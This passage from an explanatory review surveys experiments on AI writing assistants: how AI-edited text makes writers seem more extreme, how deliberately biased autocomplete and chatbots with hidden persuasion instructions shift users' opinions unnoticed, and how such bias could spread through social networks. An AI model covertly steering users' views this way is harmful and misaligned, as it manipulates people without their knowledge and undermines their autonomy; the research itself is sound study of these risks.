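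Reranking worked in the opposite direction. The more closely an attribute correlated with extremity, the more of its change disappeared when the researchers reduced extremity (r = 0.72).

This gives developers a reason to leave the distortion alone, since fixing it makes users like the product less. But the experiment doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. Reranking can only choose among drafts the AI has already written, so it can't produce a clear and moderate one if all the clear drafts are too strong. A good human editor can often write a sentence that is both, such as "I lean towards a sugar tax, but I doubt that it's fair". A model trained to do the same might avoid part of the loss, though Röttger and colleagues did not test this.

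### Effects on trust and persuasion

The last two studies, in June 2026, examined whether these impressions affect what readers do. Both used the 200 pairs of human and AI-assisted paragraphs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least.

In the fourth study, 802 readers played a trust game for real money. Each had 20 pence per round and could give any part of it to the writer of a paragraph. Readers understood that the writer would receive three times the amount given and could return some of it, so a larger gift indicated more trust. They gave 1.56 pence more to writers whose text was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.49 pence for the high-distortion pairs and 0.58 pence for the low-distortion pairs.

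The fifth study measured 7,996 readers' opinions before and after they read a paragraph. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than human ones did. The extra shift was 2.87 points when distortion was high, and there was no clear difference when it was low.

Röttger and colleagues suggest that the distortion itself explains these effects, but the design doesn't rule out better prose as the cause. AI changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the high-distortion pairs are likely to contain many poor human paragraphs, and almost any competent rewrite would gain more trust than those. The measure of distortion also counts clarity and informativeness, which writers want to improve. The studies show that approved AI text can gain its writer extra trust and influence, but not how much of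 this comes from exaggeration and how much from better prose.

Nobody had told readers about the AI, and the extra trust may also depend on their not knowing. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), an experiment with 261 people, found that disclosing AI involvement generally made writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, especially in social and interpersonal writing. Colleagues may also notice the AI use without being told. In the survey behind *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (19%) described how AI shifted work to recipients, who had to verify or redo what the sender had not reviewed. One complained of polished drafts in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics".

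### Whether people check more when more is at stake

The writers in these studies had little at stake, because they chose a paragraph for "explaining your opinion" to someone but didn't have to send it to anyone they knew. All of them lived in the UK and wrote about politics, where readers pay close attention to a person's stance. AI might distort an apology or a work email differently. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may distort less or differently.

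The closest comparison with higher stakes is *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), in which 297 people with a background in computer science each edited three abstracts of research papers. Each person earned $15, plus another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, picked at random. Some people edited the published abstracts and others edited versions by GPT-4o. The researchers told half of the participants, and none of the reviewers, whether a person or GPT-4o had written the original text.

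These people edited much more than the writers of political paragraphs did. Even in unlabelled AI abstracts they changed about 245 characters on average, or around 40 words, though this was about 63 characters fewer than in unlabelled human abstracts. They rated the AI text as more readable, and people who found an abstract more readable edited it less. Those with doctorates, however, edited the AI text more heavily. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced academics recognise the quirks of AI prose, while others mistake its fluency for quality.

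Reviewers accepted 71% of the unlabelled AI abstracts and 73% of the unlabelled human ones, so the lighter editing did no visible harm. When people knew an abstract came from an AI, the acceptance rate was 77%, though the difference may be due to chance. The paper concludes that they also edited these labelled abstracts more extensively, but its own averages don't support this (210 characters with the label and 245 without).

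The extra editing can't be explained by the stakes alone, because editing was the participants' whole task and took over an hour. They were also editing someone else's research, so they could improve the text but had no opinion of their own in it to protect. The number of characters they changed is therefore weak evidence of whether a writer like Dana would notice a missing condition.

Real stakes don't guarantee careful checking either. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a tool that drafts cover letters on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term online work. In 2023, workers sent over 75% of the AI-drafted letters within a minute of clicking the tool's button, and only about 5% after five minutes or more. Workers who had written better-tailored letters before the tool existed spent longer editing. When the same worker spent longer on a letter, it was more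 likely to win the job, though people may take more care over jobs that suit them. Only 0.44% of the AI-assisted applications succeeded, so a worker had little reason to spend ten minutes on any one letter. A single application may matter little to a freelancer even though getting a job matters a great deal, and the same is probably true of many routine emails.

### Informed choice or inattention

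A defender of these tools could say that the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiments exercised control. They had both their own text and the AI's, they were free to edit or reject the AI's version, and most of them chose it. A politician who uses a speechwriter also accepts words stronger than their own. On this view, a writer can dislike seeming extreme and still accept it for the sake of clarity.

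This is an informed choice only if writers know that the AI text makes strangers find them more extreme than they are, and they can't see that from a single paragraph. Half of those who preferred the AI text said that it reflected their opinion better, which doesn't sound like people knowingly accepting a distortion. Even a fully informed writer decides only for themselves, and the reader still gets the wrong impression.

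The reasons people give for a choice are weak evidence. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI responses and explained their choices. In 200 trials, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected and presented it as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and many wrote reasons that fitted the rejected response. The texts were unfamiliar and did not express the participants' own views. In earlier research on moral and political attitudes, which Wu cites, people noticed a third to a half of the swaps. Writers would probably notice more swaps in a paragraph about their own opinion, but they may still come up with a reason like "it reflects my opinion better" after choosing.

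Planted errors are a better test of attention. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an assistant that put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. If people had accepted suggestions at random, about 40% of those they accepted would have been faulty. The share was 14.6% for people who had learned only how to use the assistant and 22.6% for people who had also learned how it works, a difference that may be due to chance. People filtered the suggestions but still accepted many mistakes, even though all of them noticed that the assistant made mistakes and both groups reported a strong sense of control. Some corrected a suggestion after accepting it, so not every accepted mistake ended up in the letter.

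An experimenter could combine these methods to separate informed choice from inattention. They would first plant a change of meaning in some AI drafts, such as a reason that contradicts the writer's own. Writers who miss it aren't checking closely enough for their approval to mean much. Those who catch it would then see how readers rated their own version and the AI version, and choose again. If they still preferred the AI version after learning that it made them look more extreme, their preference would be informed. None of the five studies included this second choice. Dana, for example, would learn that most readers of the friendly version thought she had agreed to do the Friday report, and could then decide whether to send it.

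## Testing whether the tool shifts opinions, in one user and across a network

A test for distortion compares what readers see with what the writer thinks, so it can't detect a change in what the writer thinks. If the tool has changed Dana's mind about the Friday report, her emails will match her new opinion. Likewise, when writers said that an AI paragraph reflected their opinion better than the one they had written, they may have been right, or their opinion may have moved towards the AI paragraph.

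An opinion shift is a change in what a person believes after using an AI tool, measured against people who did not use it. The comparison is necessary because opinions also change for other reasons, such as news that comes out during the study or the thinking people do when they write about a topic.

### How to isolate an opinion shift

Suppose a company wants to know whether its writing assistant makes employees keener on a four-day week. It can't just compare employees who use the assistant with those who don't, because people who like new software may also like new working hours. It has to decide by lottery who gets the assistant. Everyone then writes a short text about the four-day week and answers a survey. Experiments of this kind use some or all of these groups:

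| Group | What people do | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Write unaided | Shows what people think after writing about the topic anyway |
| Biased assistant | Write with suggestions that favour one side | Shows the total shift |
| Assistant with the opposite bias | Write with suggestions that favour the other side | Shows whether the direction of the suggestions matters, or just having AI help |
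| Arguments only | Read the AI's arguments, then write unaided | Shows how much the arguments achieve by themselves |

Suppose average support for a four-day week, on a scale from 1 to 5, is 3.0 without AI, 3.2 among people who only read the arguments, and 3.45 among people who wrote with the assistant. The assistant shifted opinion by 0.45 points. The arguments alone account for 0.2 of this, and something about writing with suggestions accounts for the other 0.25.

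The survey should mix the question about the opinion being tested in with unrelated ones, so that people don't guess the aim and answer to please the researchers. Ideally, the researchers also ask the same question weeks before the writing task, because asking it just before could make people stick to the answer they have just given.

### Experiments with biased writing assistants

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) introduced the design in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 US adults to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model. Hidden instructions steered the model towards either praising or criticising social media. A suggestion appeared about 1.5 seconds after the writer paused, and the writer could accept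 it word by word with the tab key.

People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also shifted people's beliefs. In the survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The average for the favourable assistant's group differed from the control group's by 0.22 standard deviations (d = 0.22), and the average for the critical assistant's group differed by 0.19.

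The effect on the texts (d = 0.5) was more than twice as large as the effect on stated opinions. Much of what people wrote with the AI's help therefore didn't carry over into what they said they believed, and an audit that looked only at texts would overstate the opinion shift. Haste explains part of the effect on the texts, which was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the effect was still clear among those who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

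Jakesch and colleagues had not measured people's opinions before the task, so they asked them at the end what they had thought beforehand. The assistant had slightly shifted even these answers, which makes people's memory of their earlier opinions a poor baseline.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) added a proper baseline and a group that only read the arguments. Its two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March, had 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments.

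One experiment asked 1,485 people to write about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that always favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without it. A survey then asked for their views on testing, along with several unrelated topics. People who had used the assistant viewed testing more favourably than people who had written alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale.

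The assistant also shifted people's opinions more than the list did, so new information can't be the whole explanation. The comparison doesn't show exactly what else contributed. People read the list once, before they began, but saw the suggestions one at a time while composing an argument, when they were probably paying closer attention.

Roughly 30% of the people given the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. This finding is less certain than the main one because these people chose to refuse the suggestions and may already have differed from the control group. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who refused started further from the AI's position than the control group, and the comparison understates how far their opinions moved.

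The other experiment measured 1,097 participants' opinions weeks before they wrote. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who had the assistant shifted towards the assistant's position, while the control group's opinions did not change.

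About three-quarters of participants with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. Asking users whether a tool is biased is therefore a poor way to find out. In the earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of people noticed an imbalance when the assistant shared their view, and 30% did when it contradicted them.

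### Why suggestions can change a writer's mind

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people right after they wrote about social media with a biased assistant. The researchers replayed each session on screen and paused at key moments to ask what the person had been thinking.

Writers usually begin by searching their memory for experiences and arguments. The assistant interrupted this search by suggesting text whenever someone stopped typing for a second or two, which is when people think. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." People judged whether they agreed with the suggested sentence instead of working out what they thought. Judging took less effort, and many accepted anything they didn't object to. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but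 accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

Afterwards people changed words and added personal examples, but they usually kept the AI's framing. Some people who rejected a suggestion went on to argue against it, and so stayed on the AI's topic. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. The participants felt in control because they could reject or edit everything, but they couldn't control which ideas the assistant suggested.

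To see whether the pattern held more widely, the researchers analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text its users wrote. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97, which would raise a 20% chance of mentioning loneliness, for example, to about 50%. When the researchers counted only words that people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

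Some of this correlation probably arose because what people wrote influenced the suggestions. The assistant continued whatever the person had typed, so someone who brought up loneliness was more likely to get suggestions about loneliness. Random assignment to one of the two assistants provides firmer evidence that the suggestions also influenced the writing. The two groups wrote about different topics, broadly in line with the suggestions they received.

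The suggestions also took up users' attention. They were on the screen for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session. The AI supplied about 31% of the average text but saved only about 7.5% of the time.

Williams-Ceci described to Dolan three ways that writing something might lead people to believe it. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have written, they may infer their opinion from their own text, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. The last one best fits the people whose opinions shifted even though they accepted no suggestions, because their texts contained none of the AI's words for their opinions to match.

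### Warnings and debriefings

In the experiment with four topics, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether people would be influenced less if they knew the assistant was biased. They warned some participants before the writing task and told others straight afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift in opinion. Because the debriefing failed, an operator that discovers a bias in its tool can't assume that notifying users will undo the effect.

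Warnings have worked better in conversations with chatbots. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a warning that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Adding which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased.

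One possible reason for the difference is that a chatbot's arguments clearly come from the chatbot, so a warned user can discount them. With autocomplete, the argument ends up in the user's own text, partly in the user's own words. The wording of the warning may also matter. Orchinik and Rand explained how a model might mislead, whereas Science News likens the autocomplete study's warning to the usual notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Giving chatbot and autocomplete users the same warning would show which explanation is right.

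A warning may also change how people write without protecting what they believe. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, showed some of their 149 Indian and American participants a chart of an AI's supposed values before they wrote with it. These people relied on the AI for about 20% less of their text. The researchers didn't measure opinion shifts, and using less AI text doesn't guarantee a smaller shift, since in other research the opinions of people who accepted no suggestions shifted too. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear next to the biased suggestion to work. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI, and a tool could require users to do the same.

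### Did people guess the aim, and does a planted bias count?

The shift in opinions is unlikely to come from participants guessing the study's purpose and giving the answers they think the researchers want. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people what the study was for, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. The later experiments make this explanation even less likely. A list of one-sided arguments is at least as conspicuous as an autocomplete tool, so if people were trying to please the researchers, the list should have moved them at least as much. A warning about bias also reveals much of the study's purpose, yet it left the shift about the same.

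A desire to look consistent is harder to rule out. Someone who has just written in favour of standardised testing may hesitate to tick "no" a few minutes later, whatever they privately think. Hiding the question among others helps only a little. A survey weeks after the task would be a better test, because by then the wish to match the essay should have faded.

The researchers also deliberately gave the assistants a strong bias. In the 2023 experiment, raters judged that 86% of the full sentences suggested supported the intended side. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to learn what such a tool could do, including if someone abused it. The experiments therefore show that a one-sided assistant can shift opinions, but not that the assistants in ordinary email programs do. Those may have a weaker bias, or one that varies by topic.

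*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the positions chatbots take without special instructions shifted political attitudes among 1,523 people. But the participants weren't writing with the AI. To measure the effect of a real writing tool, an operator would have to test that tool, with its actual instructions, in place of the deliberately biased one.

### How long shifts last and how often they happen

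Both autocomplete studies measured opinions only soon after the writing task. The evidence on how long shifts last comes from chatbot studies and covers only a few weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changes in moral judgement persisted for about two weeks, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026), 521 people in the UK answered a survey two weeks after their conversations. Those who had done a role-play with the AI were still slightly more supportive of refugees, but this result was exploratory and was not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

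Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a larger test, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.10.

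But people use a writing tool repeatedly, so new exposure could offset any fading. The main experiment by Velez and colleagues is the closest test of this. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and gave 3,160 registered US voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some people who had used the normal chatbot had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds on the same issue.

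Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion was building up.

The main obstacle to persuasion was a lack of opportunities. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. Among people who did have a persuasive conversation because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. A passing mention in a chat about something else is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as a little more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

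This near-null result doesn't transfer directly to autocomplete. A chatbot has to steer the conversation towards basic income, whereas a person writing about basic income has already chosen the topic, and a biased assistant can comment on every sentence. But most people seldom write about such things. Velez and colleagues cite a count by Anthropic in which about 5.75% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If a writing assistant shifts opinion by 0.45 points among people who use it to write about an issue, and one user in twenty does so, the average shift across all users is about 0.02 points. An operator needs to know both shifts, but a laboratory experiment measures only the shift among people who write about the issue.

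### How a bias could spread through a network

Even people who never use the tool read messages from those who do. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out what happens when an AI slightly changes the posts people in a social network read. They based it on the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed in 1990 to describe how people influence one another.

Opinions in the model run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In every round, each person combines their original opinion with what their contacts seem to think:

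new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average apparent opinion of contacts

λ (lambda) stands for a person's stubbornness. Someone with λ = 1 would never change their opinion, and someone with λ = 0.3 gives 30% of the weight to their original opinion and 70% to the average of their contacts' opinions. That average can count some contacts more than others.

Without AI, contacts seem to think what they really think. With AI editing, a person whose opinion is x appears to hold the opinion

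y = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here ν (nu) is the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and m is the weight that the person's real opinion keeps. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, a person at 0.4 appears to be at 0.46, and a person at 0.9 appears to be at 0.86. The AI pulls everyone towards 0.7, which has the same effect as adding an invisible contact who influences everybody and whose own opinion never changes.

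The long-run result is easiest to calculate when everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. Let X₀ be the average original opinion and X the current average. The rule for the whole network is then

next X = λX₀ + (1 − λ)(mX + (1 − m)ν)

Eventually the average stops changing, so "next X" equals X. Solving for X and subtracting X₀ gives

X − X₀ = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × (1 − m)(ν − X₀)

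The last part, (1 − m)(ν − X₀), is the one-off bias, meaning the average change the AI makes to people's original opinions before they influence one another. The fraction in front of it is the amplification factor.

With λ = 0.3, m = 0.8, ν = 0.7 and an average original opinion of 0.4, the one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The amplification factor is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.59, so the lasting shift is about 0.095. The population's average opinion moves from fairly clearly against to almost exactly neutral, at 0.495. Without the AI, it would have stayed at 0.4.

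The shift builds up over several rounds. In the first round, people read posts that are on average 0.06 too favourable and give them 70% of the weight, so the average opinion rises by 0.042. In the next round, their contacts' actual opinions are on average 0.042 more favourable. The AI passes on 80% of that rise and people give it 70% of the weight, which adds another 0.024. The round after that adds 0.013, and the increases keep shrinking until the total reaches 0.095.

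Stubbornness makes a large difference. With the other numbers unchanged:

| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification factor | Lasting shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.193 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.050 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.024 |

A network can therefore also dampen a bias. It amplifies the bias only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which in this example means a stubbornness below about 0.44.

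A large amplification factor doesn't always mean a large shift. If the AI hardly changes anything (m = 0.99), the factor rises from 1.59 to 2.28, but the one-off bias is only 0.003 and the lasting shift is less than 0.01.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on part of the real Twitter network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves fitted to the bias they had measured in Gemma 3 12B's edits. They gave users varying degrees of stubbornness and let only some use the AI. When 60% used it, the average opinion on abortion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias. The lasting shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI's bias favoured the smaller side, and it grew as users became less stubborn. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks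 gave similar results.

### What the network result depends on

The ratio of 8.9 is the highest across many settings, not a forecast for Twitter. The researchers took the network and the AI's bias from real data, but they chose the users' stubbornness and original opinions themselves.

Stubbornness is the most important assumption, and it is hard to measure. In the worked example, people give 70% of the weight to what others seem to think. Earlier studies of groups support the general form of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but they don't show how far people drift from their original views after reading AI-edited posts. The available experiments found small movements. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, one AI-assisted paragraph moved readers only 1.41 points out of 100 further than a human-written one did. The long-run shift could therefore be much smaller than the example suggests, though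 these results don't refute the model, because a round could stand for a day or a month and small movements can add up.

The simulations also assume that people who use the AI let it edit every post, and that the AI always has the same bias. Real users write some posts themselves, and companies update their models. People may also use several tools, whose biases would cancel out if they pointed in different directions. But the audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies mostly had similar biases, which gives some reason to doubt that they would cancel out. Simulated readers take every post at face value, whereas real readers might discount one that sounds like AI. The simulations also leave out influences from outside the network, such as elections and news stories.

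The model could understate the effect because its AI changes only how a person's opinion looks to others, not the opinion itself. In the autocomplete experiments, the writers' own opinions changed. If both effects occur in real life, a biased tool could influence the writer as well as the readers.

Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform. Researchers would need to assign the tool to whole communities that rarely read one another's posts, such as separate forums or a company's offices in different countries. If they gave it to randomly chosen individuals, as in the autocomplete experiments, people in the control group would read posts by people who had the tool. Their opinions might shift too, and the difference between the groups would underestimate the tool's effect. Researchers would survey everyone before the tool arrived and again months later. The study would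 need many communities, because one local controversy can change the opinions of everyone in a forum at once.

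## Tracking changes in how users write, speak and treat each other

A survey of opinions would miss changes in habits. After a few months with the friendly button, Dana may write "happy to help" without pressing it, struggle to write a blunt email on her own, or put off a talk with her manager. An operator can look for such changes after launch, but has to separate the tool's effect from other causes. Hancock told Stanford HAI in 2020 that the cheerful tone of Gmail's suggested replies could change language on a large scale or be "what people would have said anyway".

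### Telling an effect of the tool from a general trend

Text from before the launch shows how people used to write, but not how they would write now without the tool. A staggered release can help estimate that. For example, a company could give the friendly button to half its offices, chosen by lottery, in March and to the rest in September, and count the emails in each group that contain "happy to".

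| | Before March | June to August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with the tool | 10% | 18% | +8 points |
| Offices still waiting | 12% | 15% | +3 points |

The waiting offices show a general trend of 3 points, which leaves 5 points to attribute to the tool. Researchers call this calculation difference-in-differences. It assumes that both sets of offices would have changed equally without the tool, so the company should check that they changed at the same rate in the previous year. The waiting offices should also show a jump after September. Once everyone has the tool, there is no comparison group, so long-term monitoring needs a small, randomly chosen group that goes without it for longer.

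The company should compare people by access to the tool, as in the experiment with essays on money and happiness, rather than by how much they use it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in which Alibaba released AI suggestions to randomly chosen customer-service agents. The lowest-performing fifth of agents followed the suggestions about 39% of the time and the highest-performing fifth about 18%, so comparing heavy and light users would largely mean comparing weak agents with strong ones. Comparing by access does dilute the effect, because people with access don't always use the tool. Cui and colleagues found that access to Freelancer.com's tool made cover letters 0.16 standard deviations better tailored to the job, but workers wrote only 16.8% of all letters with its help.

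Another weakness of counting "happy to" is that the button may have inserted the phrase. To find out whether Dana has changed, the company would have to count only words she typed herself, or ask her to write something without the tool.

### Whether writers start to sound alike

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 people in India and 58 in the US to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o provided autocomplete suggestions to 65 of them, chosen at random. The researchers hadn't told the model to favour American content, but the first food it suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

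The researchers used an embedding model to score how similar the texts were. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. A program trained to identify a writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. For the leave emails, which don't mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing India would have been right about 55% of the time. AI shifted Indian writers' texts towards unaided American writing more than it shifted American writers' texts towards unaided Indian writing. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the result, because the AI reduced errors about equally in both countries.

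Only 24 Indian participants wrote without AI, too few to tell whether the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three of those 24 picked Christmas, compared with five of the 36 who had AI. The similarity result is also less certain than its tiny p-value suggests, because the test treats thousands of pairs of texts as independent even though each text appears in dozens of pairs. And because the AI supplied about half of the Indian participants' text, the experiment shows that assisted texts become more similar, but it doesn't show whether people write differently once the suggestions stop.

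A customer-support team may want its agents' writing to become more alike, though people writing personal letters probably would not. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Access raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among the less skilled. The similarity between the messages of low-skilled and high-skilled agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among those with the assistant and stayed flat among those without. The researchers call this result suggestive, because a change in what customers ask about could also change the messages.

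### Whether AI vocabulary spreads into speech

Unscripted speech is a better test of whether people themselves have changed, since nobody can accept an AI suggestion mid-sentence while speaking. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be spontaneous conversation. They looked at words that ChatGPT often adds when it edits human text, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous".

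To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour. They chose the mix to closely follow the frequency of "delve" in the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its control 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was around 30% in business and education podcasts, and there was none in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and eight less common, though the change was clear for only 15 of them. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates, they found no such rise.

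From mid-2024 the use of "delve" fell, eventually below its control. By then the word was well known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Showcase", "boast" and "meticulous" stayed common. An operator that tracked only "delve" would have wrongly concluded that AI's influence on word choice was over.

The podcasts can't show how a word reached a speaker, who may have picked it up from another guest or an AI-edited article. So Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 3% had noticed anything about its vocabulary. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024)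 found that people similarly carried an AI assistant's words into spoken interviews. The interviewers did not know which words the assistant had used.

These experiments measured the effect soon after exposure. The effect was similar in size to what other studies have found when people talk to each other, so picking up a partner's words isn't unique to conversations with AI. But millions of people now share the same few AI conversation partners, which is unusual.

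### Smart replies and how people see each other

Before large language models were common, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, tested how smart replies affect a conversation. In the first of two experiments, 219 pairs of strangers discussed a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. The researchers randomly decided whether each person had access to Google's suggested replies, and partners could not see who had them. Access increased messages sent per minute by 10.2%, and smart replies made up 14.3% of all messages.

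People rated partners who used more smart replies as more cooperative and felt closer to them. Friendly people might click on more suggestions anyway, so the researchers compared the ratings of partners who did and didn't get access in the lottery, then scaled up the difference to account for how much access increased use. By this estimate, a partner who switched from no smart replies to nothing but smart replies would gain 15.7 points on the cooperation questionnaire, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 29 points. At the actual average use of 14.3%, the gain would be about 2 points.

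But people who believed that their partner was using smart replies rated that partner as less cooperative and more dominant, and felt less close to them, regardless of the partner's actual use. Suspected and actual use correlated only weakly (0.22). Suspicion was not randomly assigned, so the study doesn't prove that it lowers the ratings. For example, stiff writing may make a partner seem both unfriendly and automated. The review *Human 2.0?* links such penalties to the impression that the sender has outsourced personal effort.

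In the second experiment, 291 pairs received positive smart replies, negative ones, Google's or none. Conversations with negative replies were more negative in tone than those with Google's (d = 0.32), but Google's replies did not make conversations clearly more positive than having none. When the researchers removed the smart replies from the transcripts, the differences almost disappeared, so the tone had changed because of the suggestions people clicked on rather than what they wrote themselves.

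In the first experiment, people whose partners used smart replies also typed more positive messages of their own, which points slightly the other way. An earlier study, described in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), found that positive suggestions did not make the messages users composed more positive. The evidence that smart replies change people's own tone is therefore weak. All of it comes from short chats, and Hohenstein and colleagues' participants had no relationship to protect.

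### Who talks to whom

AI suggestions can also affect whether people keep talking to those they disagree with. For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado had 711 people discuss a divisive political topic in small chat groups. After each of four three-minute rounds, people could stay, switch groups or start a new one. Some had no AI. Others received suggestions from GPT-4o, which the researchers instructed to "reinforce the participant's stance (even if it is divisive)" in one condition and to acknowledge the other members' views and look for common ground in another.

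The researchers measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, where 1 means that people talk only to the like-minded and 0 means that they mix at random. With suggestions aimed at finding common ground, the correlation fell by 0.135 over the session, a clear improvement over having no AI. The stance-reinforcing suggestions did not change the correlation significantly, but they widened the gap in opinion between groups. Only 6.4% of participants ever changed their stance, so the groups became more mixed mainly because people changed whom they talked to.

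Simply telling people to be cooperative and acknowledge others' points did not reduce segregation. This suggests that the reduction came from giving people ready-made wording. However, the researchers ran this condition in May 2026, most of a year after the others, and did not randomly assign participants between it and the earlier conditions.

This is evidence of a benefit, from 20 sessions per condition, but it doesn't show that the effect would last beyond twelve minutes of discussion or occur in an office or family, where people can't easily change groups. The stance-reinforcing assistant was also more combative than most commercial tools. People sent 96.3% of the suggestions they used without edits, so some may have sounded more conciliatory than they felt. An operator that wants the benefit should also test for this distortion.

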